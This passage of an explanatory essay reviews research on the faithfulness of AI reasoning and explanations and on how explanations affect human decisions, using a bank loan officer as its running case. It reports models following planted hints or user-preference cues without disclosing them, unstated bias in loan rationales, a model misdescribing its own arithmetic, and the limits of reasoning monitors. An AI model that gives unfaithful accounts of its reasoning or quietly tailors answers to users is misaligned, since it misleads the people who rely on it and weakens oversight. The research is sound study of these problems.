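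These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but this doesn't prove that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated version of the model and a different judge could explain the gap. The judge that decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint is usually another language model, and the rate depends on which judge is used. For Young's cases, the overall rate was 69.7% with one classifier and 82.6% with another. A bank should therefore be wary of a supplier who quotes a single faithfulness rate.

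Young's most important result for the officer is probably that models acknowledged the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, although they may leave it out because final answers are short. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

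Medical questions give similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini followed wrong hints 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open models, including several released that year. The cues revealed a preference of the user's, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. The model received the same words either in the user's message or from a tool, a program that fetches information such as e-mails. The study used a stricter standard than Young's. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, because reasoning can mention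 a preference without disclosing that the model is following it.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when a summary stated it. When the models were told to attribute information to its source, the gap in how often they followed a cue without disclosing it narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because they disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

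The gap may be partly an artefact of using two-sided questions. A model unaffected by the cue could still match the user's preference by chance, and it would then have no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but probably didn't remove it.

The result still matters for decision aids, which receive most of their information through tools. Suppose the bank's aid can read the officer's e-mails, which show that she distrusts applicants with large debts. If the aid adjusts its recommendation to suit her without telling her, she may mistake its agreement for independent support for her view.

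### Loan decisions without planted hints

Models also give unfaithful reasons for ordinary questions, so the problem is not limited to artificial tests with planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases in which a model gives the same yes-or-no answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

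*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the loan officer's situation. The researchers had seven models released in 2025 approve or reject up to 2,500 invented loan applications. A language model read a few applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's gender or how formal the writing was. It then wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that attribute. The researchers checked whether the attribute shifted the approval rate, and whether the reasoning cited it when the decision changed. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

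Five of the seven models favoured women by roughly two percentage points without mentioning gender. Two models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

One pair of applications differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, with the rationale that the debt ratio was an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, with the rationale that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each rationale would look reasonable to an officer who saw only that file.

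That pair alone doesn't prove that religion changed the decision, because a model may answer differently when asked again. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of pairs. Some rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended attribute, although the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed attributes to prevent this. The effects are small enough that religion or gender probably didn't decide any particular applicant's case, but at a bank that handles 100,000 applications a year, a three-point shift would change thousands of decisions.

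### Looking inside the model

The cue test shows that something is missing from a rationale, but not how the model reached its answer. Researchers can sometimes find out more with an attribution graph, which maps part of the model's internal calculation for one piece of text. Unlike a graph drawn from the model's words, it comes from the numbers inside the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

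1. Train a substitute for part of the model. The substitute consists of "features", units that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.
2. Run the text through the model and record which features are active. Add error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. These contributions are the edges.
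4. Remove the features and edges that matter least, and group similar features together.
5. Suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When they asked it to add 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the last digit of the sum, 5. Together they gave the answer, 95.

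The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through adjustments to its internal numbers that no text described.

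The explanation would still help someone who only wants to check the sum, because carrying the 1 is a correct method. In the terms used for the loan case, it is a good justification. But it is an unfaithful explanation of how the model got the answer, so it would mislead someone who wants to predict when the model will make mistakes.

In another example, similar to the cue test, the researchers gave the model a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and then multiplying it by 5. They told the model that a person had got 4 as the final answer. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Although the model gave this reasoning before its answer, it had worked backwards from the hint.

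Explanations can also be right. Given a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, the model suggested asking about vision problems and explained that her symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, although the description never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead. A doctor who read only the model's explanation couldn't tell that it was more faithful than the one about addition.

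An attribution graph captures only part of the calculation. In tests on a small research model, the substitute alone chose the same next word as the original about half the time. The error terms make the substitute's output match the original's on the text under study, but they have no interpretation. Even with them, the substitute may reach the output by a different mechanism. The graphs also leave out why the model moved information from one part of the text to another, so in the cosine example, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the hint.

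Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. These results are from March 2025 and may not apply to the larger models of late 2026. A loan officer could hardly use such a graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning.

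### The case for written reasons

The strongest defence of written reasoning is that models sometimes need it. A model performs a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Emmons and others, cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, argue that on sufficiently complex tasks the written steps are a necessary part of the decision. A reader can then follow at least some of the model's reasoning.

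Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake to it, then checking whether the answer changes. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, the effect varied greatly between tasks. The loan aid's written steps probably matter most if it has to calculate a debt ratio from thirty repayments in three currencies. It can compare 52% with 40% without written steps, so it could reach a refusal before it writes anything. The paragraph may therefore be a better guide to the arithmetic than to the reason for the recommendation.

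Arcuschin and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach an answer. For example, a model may need to write out its calculation of an applicant's debt ratio, but still let the applicant's religion affect how it uses the result without saying so.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This seems right, since every explanation omits something, and a hint might work by changing the steps the model writes, which then do produce the answer. But this argument doesn't help an owner if the omitted fact is a pivotal condition, as the missed payment is under rule A.

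Written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is not a complete explanation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The advantage was much smaller when Gema and colleagues had another model look for answers tailored to the user's preferences. When this monitor compared a tailored answer with an untailored one, it scored the tailored one higher a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the reasoning improved this by at most two percentage points, with no clear improvement for cues from tools. A model probably has to write out a plan to cheat on a long task, but it can lean slightly towards what the user wants to hear without this appearing in its reasoning.

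If a rationale cites a source for a claim, the officer can check the claim without knowing whether it influenced the model, as Fok and Weld argue. But she can't use the source to check why the aid recommended refusal.

### What the loan officer can check

Suppose the bank's aid is now a language model that in effect follows either rule A or rule B, and the officer receives this paragraph:

> The bank should refuse this loan. The applicant's debt ratio is 52%, well above the limit of 40%. His record also shows a missed payment. According to the bank's annual lending report, borrowers above the limit default twice as often as others. The debt ratio was the main reason for this recommendation, and the missed payment made no difference to it. Nothing apart from his finances influenced the recommendation.

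The sentences read as though they were all equally well supported, but the officer can't check them all in the same way.

| Claim | Can she check it? |
|---|---|
| His debt ratio is 52% and the limit is 40% | Yes, by dividing his repayments by his income and reading the lending policy |
| His record shows a missed payment | Yes, and she also knows that the bank caused it |
| Borrowers above the limit default twice as often | Yes, by opening the report, although it can't tell her whether this man will default |
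| The debt ratio was the main reason | Not by reading, and "main" is too vague to test |
| The missed payment made no difference | Not by reading, but she can remove it and run the aid again |
| Nothing apart from his finances played a part | Not from this file |

The first three claims are about the man, the policy and other borrowers. If they are true, they are true regardless of what happened inside the model, and she can use them in her own decision. The other three are about the aid, and the model could write them under either rule. The claim about the missed payment, for example, is true only under rule B.

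The officer should therefore treat that claim as a prediction and test it. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so she should run the file several times with the missed payment and several times without it. If ten runs with the missed payment all recommend refusal and ten runs without it all recommend approval, the claim is wrong. Such errors may well be common, since the text-only systems that matched patients to clinical trials often kept their decisions after researchers removed the stated reasons.

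Only the bank can test the last claim. It would have to change the branch, the name or the style of writing in thousands of files, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and compare the recommendations. Until it does, the officer has no grounds for believing the claim, and the bank would do better to stop the aid from writing it.

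## Whether explanations help people decide or mislead them

Even if the loan officer reads each written rationale carefully, she will have to accept or reject some recommendations without being able to verify the reasons given. Researchers can measure how explanations affect decisions by giving one group an aid's recommendations alone and another group the same recommendations with explanations. In most recent experiments, the explanations barely changed how often people decided correctly. In several, they made people more willing to accept the aid's recommendations, including the wrong ones.

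### How an explanation can mislead while accuracy rises

An explanation is misleading if it makes the owner accept more recommendations without making her better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Even a faithful explanation can mislead in this sense. Under rule B, "Refused: debt ratio of 52% exceeds the 40% limit" is faithful, but it would mislead an officer who found it so conclusive that she stopped checking whether the bank had counted a loan the man had already repaid.

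Suppose a bank officer must approve or refuse each of 100 applications, and the decision aid is right about 80 of them. When she sees only its recommendations, she accepts 64 of the 80 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. She rejects the other 12 wrong ones, so she makes 76 correct decisions. The bank then adds a persuasive paragraph to every recommendation.

| | Recommendation alone | With a persuasive explanation |
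|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 80 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong recommendations accepted) | 40% | 80% |

The bank could truthfully report that explanations raised the decision-maker's accuracy from 76% to 80%. But the aid alone is also right in 80% of cases, so her involvement doesn't improve accuracy. Without explanations, she was slightly less accurate than the aid overall but caught 12 of its 20 mistakes, whereas with them she catches four.

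A defender of the explanation could reply that four more correct decisions are still an improvement. The explanation has reduced her under-reliance, meaning that she rejects correct recommendations less often. Such rejections can do harm. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus (a condition of the gullet), examiners reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases because they disregarded correct suggestions.

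But the bank could have got the same 80 correct decisions by telling the officer to accept everything. The gain also depends on how good the aid is. Suppose the bank starts lending in a region where the aid is right about only 60 applicants in 100. If the officer still accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, she decides 65 cases correctly. With her old habits, she would have decided 72 correctly.

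Psychologists separate the two changes in her behaviour with signal detection theory. If H is the share of right recommendations she accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, then:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ measures how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones, and c measures how much it takes to convince her. The persuasive paragraph lowers d′ from 1.09 to 0.80 and c from −0.29 to −1.24. She becomes somewhat worse at spotting mistakes and much easier to convince, although her accuracy rises.

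### What explanations add to a recommendation

The broadest recent evidence is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people classified cases. People who had an aid with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no aid, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had an aid without explanations. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the second difference would be less than one percentage point.

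Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated how likely each study's methods were to bias its result. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk.

The differences between types of explanation were not statistically significant. Feature attributions, such as those from SHAP, added 0.11 standard deviations and examples of similar cases added 0.07, while counterfactuals had an estimated effect of −0.02.

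The result for counterfactuals is surprising because they are the clearest way to tell rule A from rule B in the loan case. One possible reason is that the officer in that case can spot the mistake from a counterfactual only because she also knows that the payment system failed. Someone with only the aid's information would learn what the recommendation depends on, but would have no new reason to think it right or wrong. The meta-analysis doesn't separate these two situations, so its average may understate how much counterfactuals help an owner who has information the aid lacks.

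Average accuracy also can't reveal a misleading explanation, as the 100-case example shows, so researchers have to report separately what people do when the aid is right and when it is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* looks at radiology reports that people tended to misread on their own. When the AI's prediction was right, 88.9% of their final answers were correct with an explanation and 76.4% without one. This is a substantial benefit, but a misleading explanation would produce the same rise, because it also makes people accept more of the AI's correct predictions.

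*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the 100-case example. In the study, 320 members of the public predicted facts about real people, such as whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, from details such as study time and absences. Everyone also saw a prediction from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

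Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions, but participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, which is what a misleading explanation would cause. Unlike in the 100-case example, accuracy didn't rise, probably because the extra mistakes cancelled out the extra correct decisions.

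Reliance increased at first as the explanations became more persuasive, but it seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. These explanations also made people take longer to decide. About 30% of participants beat GPT-4o's accuracy when they saw its prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when they saw either kind of persuasive explanation, although this difference could be due to chance.

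An owner can't judge from her own confidence whether an explanation has helped. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment that showed participants the aid's answer first and then its explanation. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation, but their confidence rose. The aid was right about 76% of the time, as the researchers had told them, so most would have done better by always following it.

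In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision aid were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the aid than without it, but their confidence didn't match the aid's accuracy.

### How doctors respond to explanations

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a survey of 33 physicians in which 88% agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a box drawn around the suspicious area, together with a written report, above the other kinds of explanation. But when the survey included false diagnoses, half the physicians trusted them across all the kinds of explanation tested.

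Wrong advice can influence experts even when it is only a category on a standard scale. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real aids may be wrong much less often, so these figures don't predict how many mistakes a hospital would have. But they suggest that removing a bad explanation won't protect the decision owner if the recommendation stays.

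Adding a saliency map to an AI prediction doesn't seem to help much. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

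Citations might help more because a doctor can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answers.

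The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study's figures imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, so on average the physicians would have done better by copying it every time. How much they relied on CORA depended greatly on whether they thought its sources supported its answer.

| Starting point and the better response | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
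|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources, because a supporting source was good evidence that CORA was right. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But this also made it dangerous when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. Physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 such cases.

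The experiment can't show whether the citations were misleading overall, because no physician saw CORA's answers without them. Chanda and colleagues also relied on the physicians' own ratings of the sources. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have rated its sources more generously, and the questions on which a source seemed to support a wrong answer may have been harder. The two groups in the bottom row of the table are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

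Some clinical studies are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes one that deliberately varied whether the aid was right. Explanations improved the clinicians' overall performance, which counted both agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the particular image than with explanations based on typical examples. They could presumably compare those features with what they saw.

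The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help less experienced people. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, some written by a language model, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. These findings can both be true, because a novice has more to learn from a good explanation but less knowledge to recognise a bad one.

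### Earlier experiments and the cost of checking

Bansal, Wu and colleagues had noticed the main problem several years earlier. Their paper *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out that explanations had improved people's decisions only in studies where the aid alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the person using the aid. We would expect this from the 100-case example, since anything that makes people accept more advice from an aid more accurate than they are will raise their score.

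Bansal and colleagues used three datasets and an AI aid about as accurate as the participants. People using the aid did better than either people or the aid alone, because the two made different mistakes. Explanations didn't increase this benefit, but they made people more likely to accept the aid's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, and a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That drop combines the effects of the biased predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse. But the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias, which is evidence against the hope that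 clinicians who can see what a model relied on will notice when it relied on the wrong thing.

People can also design explanations to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that people with legal training could come to trust a bail model that used race and gender if its explanation mentioned only facts correlated with them. Such an explanation can closely match the model's outputs, so testing how well it predicts them wouldn't reveal the problem. Like the models built to fool LIME and SHAP, it relies on the reader having no other evidence. Language models make this kind of deception easier. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which explanations written to deceive were more persuasive than accurate ones.

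According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found in five earlier studies with 731 people that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that a good explanation lets people verify the answer, as a line drawn through a maze does. It also suggests that the same explanation could help with one task and fail with another, which may be why the meta-analysis found no type of explanation that was generally best.

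### Graphs compared with text

If the effort of checking contributes to over-reliance, a clearer format might reduce over-reliance without changing the content. Wang and colleagues tested this with Graphionale, their tool for drawing a language model's reasons as a graph. Some of their 204 participants saw graphs, and others saw text with headings and bullet points. Both formats contained the same information because the software produced them from the same set of reasons and objections.

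Roughly half the participants solved verbal problems, such as working out when someone could have visited a park from a list of their activities that day. The rest solved visual puzzles where they had to find the pattern in a grid of shapes. For each of 15 problems, participants gave an answer, read the reasons and could then change their answer.

The participants were lay people from the United States. The researchers chose the aid's answers to the 15 problems in advance, making five wrong, and had GPT-5.4 write reasons for each answer. The screen showed these reasons without a separate recommendation, although a reader could tell which answer they supported.

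| Graphs compared with text | Verbal problems | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 14.4 points less often | no significant difference reported |
| Rejected a wrong answer and found the right one (error correction) | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Rejected a right answer (under-reliance) | no significant difference reported | 18.6 points more often |
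| Satisfaction | lower | higher |

Graphs helped people notice mistakes on the verbal problems. They reduced over-reliance by 19.9 points on the hard problems but didn't help on the easy ones. This may be because graphs save people from having to reconstruct an argument, which is only necessary when the argument is long. The benefit also seemed concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants who scored low on that trait did about equally well with graphs and text.

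On the visual puzzles, graphs made people worse at correcting errors at both levels of difficulty. To check a statement about a pattern, participants had to find the shapes it referred to in the original picture, and the graph of abstract statements didn't help them find those shapes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graphs made people feel they understood, and that this feeling replaced real checking. Participants did spend less time on each puzzle with graphs than with text (28.2 seconds against 36.7).

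This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the increase in under-reliance. If the graphs had only made the reasons more convincing, people would have rejected fewer right answers. The graphs seem to have made it harder to tell good reasons from bad ones, which is a different failure from misleading people in the sense defined here. Organisations should therefore measure under-reliance as well, or they could mistake confusion for healthy scepticism.

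In each case, people preferred the format that served them worse. On the verbal problems, they found graphs less satisfying, less usable and more demanding than text. One participant lost trust in the AI after the graph exposed an error, which is roughly what a safeguard should do. On the visual puzzles, people found graphs more engaging and helpful, though also more demanding. A bank that chose an explanation format by asking loan officers which they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

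The study compared graphs with text, so it doesn't show that either is better than giving people no reasons. The fixed answers also limit how far its results apply to real aids. When Wang and colleagues examined the reasons GPT-5.4 had written for wrong answers, they found missing evidence, false statements and conclusions that didn't follow. These flaws were almost entirely absent from the reasons for right answers, so a careful reader could use them to detect a mistake. But a real aid that gets a loan application wrong may give reasons without any visible flaw. In the original loan case under rule A, the graph would be logical even though the missed payment was the bank's fault.

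### Deciding before seeing the advice

A recommendation can influence how people read the evidence, so one remedy is to have them decide before they see the recommendation. This is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts automatic agreement and makes the user think. Other versions make people wait for the advice or ask for it. *AI Watchdog* cites 2021 research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that such features reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

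Despite the measured benefit, delaying the advice or asking for a provisional decision first can make people accept fewer recommendations, both accurate and inaccurate, according to earlier studies cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). People may therefore reject correct advice, whereas a misleading explanation can lead them to accept incorrect advice.

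In the 100-case example, suppose that deciding first leads the officer to accept 56 of the 80 right recommendations and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Her over-reliance falls from 40% to 30%, but she now decides only 70 cases correctly instead of 76. She accepts fewer recommendations of both kinds and is no better at telling them apart. Deciding first could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one, but a lower rate of over-reliance doesn't show that it does.

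*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that participants in Buçinca's research often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People of this kind also gained nothing from Graphionale's graphs.

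Deciding first has mixed effects partly because people tend to stick with whatever comes first. In two experiments described by Mastrianni and colleagues, people who saw a prediction at the start were better able to move away from it if it was wrong when they had more time. More time also made people more likely to accept advice they saw only after making their own decision. A rushed owner may therefore cling to the advice if she sees it first, or to her own first impression if she decides before seeing it.

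The loan officer would probably benefit from deciding before she sees the AI's recommendation. She would read the file, remember that the payment system had failed, and note that the missed payment shouldn't count, before a recommendation to refuse could make the man look like a bad risk. But once she saw that recommendation, she would still need to know whether it depended on the missed payment to interpret the disagreement.

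### Showing evidence without a recommendation

A more radical remedy is to withhold the recommendation. Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", which *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) defines as presenting competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach of "recommend and defend", in which an aid gives an answer and then explains why it is correct.

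In the loan case, the screen might list the debt ratio and the missed payment as reasons to refuse, and the man's steady job as a reason to approve. The aid would make no recommendation, so the officer wouldn't need to know which rule it followed.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea with 290 members of the public. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. A control group had no aid, and the rest had one that was right 70% of the time. Some of them saw its recommendation, with or without an explanation, while others saw no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainties.

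The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy or in their ability to tell real themes from false ones (d′). But recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed to say a theme was present (c). This threshold was 0.19 lower than the control group's with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with an explanation added. People who saw evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as the control group.

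Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because comparing accuracy alone would not reveal it. It matters most when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If people were judging whether a suspect's files match a crime, a lower threshold would mean more false accusations, even with the same total number of errors. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds shifted just as much. This suggests that expertise may not prevent the shift, though the evidence is indirect because no professionals took part.

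Participants who saw evidence without a recommendation also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. The extra time did not make them more accurate, although their ability to tell real themes from false ones improved the most between the training and test phases. A nutrition study that Mastrianni and colleagues cite also found that people learned more when they saw the AI's explanations without its recommendations, but learned nothing extra when a recommendation followed their own decision.

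Mastrianni and colleagues tested two AI displays on 35 clinicians, who decided under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The first display organised the patient's information, and it didn't significantly improve decisions compared with no AI support. The second also gave a recommendation at the end, which was wrong a quarter of the time. With this display, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without AI support.

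This is weaker support for keeping the recommendation than it first appears, because the difference between the two displays was not itself statistically significant and the recommendation may not explain all of it. Clinicians often decided before the recommendation appeared. Of the final answers they gave while the case was still being described, 64% were correct in the condition with recommendations and 55% in the one without, although the displays had offered the same kind of information up to that point. Some of this gap may exist because clinicians later corrected their wrong answers, leaving mostly right ones among the early answers, and some may be chance.

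Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and then switched to a wrong answer in only two, which suggests that late advice did little harm. Several said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and think. Information shown without a recommendation can't do that, because it doesn't challenge a person's first impression.

Whether to withhold the recommendation depends partly on how much more accurate the aid is than the person. If physicians who saw MAI-DxO's evidence but not its diagnosis did only slightly better than physicians working alone, many patients would lose the benefit of MAI-DxO's accuracy. The loan officer may lose much less without a recommendation, since she has information about her applicants that the aid lacks.

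Withholding the recommendation also relies on people reading the evidence. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants given language model answers opened a linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, they put the documents on the same screen, and participants used them heavily. Participants who trusted the AI system more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents, so the people who most needed to check the evidence were probably the least likely to do so.

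Time also matters, because some people evidently prefer to judge for themselves when they have time and documents they can read. When Warren and colleagues piloted the experiment with a few people and no time limit, the participants often became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the system's verdict and explanation. The researchers had to add a five-minute limit and change the question to get participants to pay attention to the AI.

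### Telling people how their decisions turned out

Another remedy is to leave the explanation as it is and tell people afterwards whether they were right. Over many cases, they could learn which of the aid's reasons to trust. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues to look for this effect. That review had found that people and AI together generally did worse than the better of the two alone.

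Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by an estimated 0.30, although the range of plausible values, −0.18 to 0.48, includes no benefit. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

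This fits the idea that explanations help people who can learn when to believe them. But none of the studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways too. Marusich and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every decision, and the explanations still did not improve accuracy. Participants may have needed more than 20 cases to learn from, or the explanations may have contained nothing that distinguished right predictions from wrong ones.

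People can also fail to learn from clear evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the system was. By treating these patients differently, the physicians produced results that seemed to confirm the classification.

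A loan officer faces a harder version of this problem. If she approves a loan, she may have to wait years to find out whether the borrower repays it. If she follows the aid's recommendation to refuse one, she will never find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. She can therefore learn something from experience about the aid's mistaken approvals, but almost nothing about its mistaken refusals.

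## Setting and testing the standard for a particular decision

A loan officer who almost never finds out that a refusal was a mistake can't learn from experience which of the aid's explanations to trust. So her bank has to decide in advance what she needs to see, and then test whether she can use it. A hospital would have to decide this separately, because the right amount of explanation depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much time the person who owns the decision has to check for mistakes.

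### What the standard depends on

The main official guidance in Britain is the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022). It says that using an AI system should not make anyone less accountable for a decision, so organisations should explain AI-assisted decisions even when a person makes the final choice. It sets out good practice and isn't a statutory code. No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but a notice in one chapter of the ICO's online version, *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, says the guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in data-protection law.

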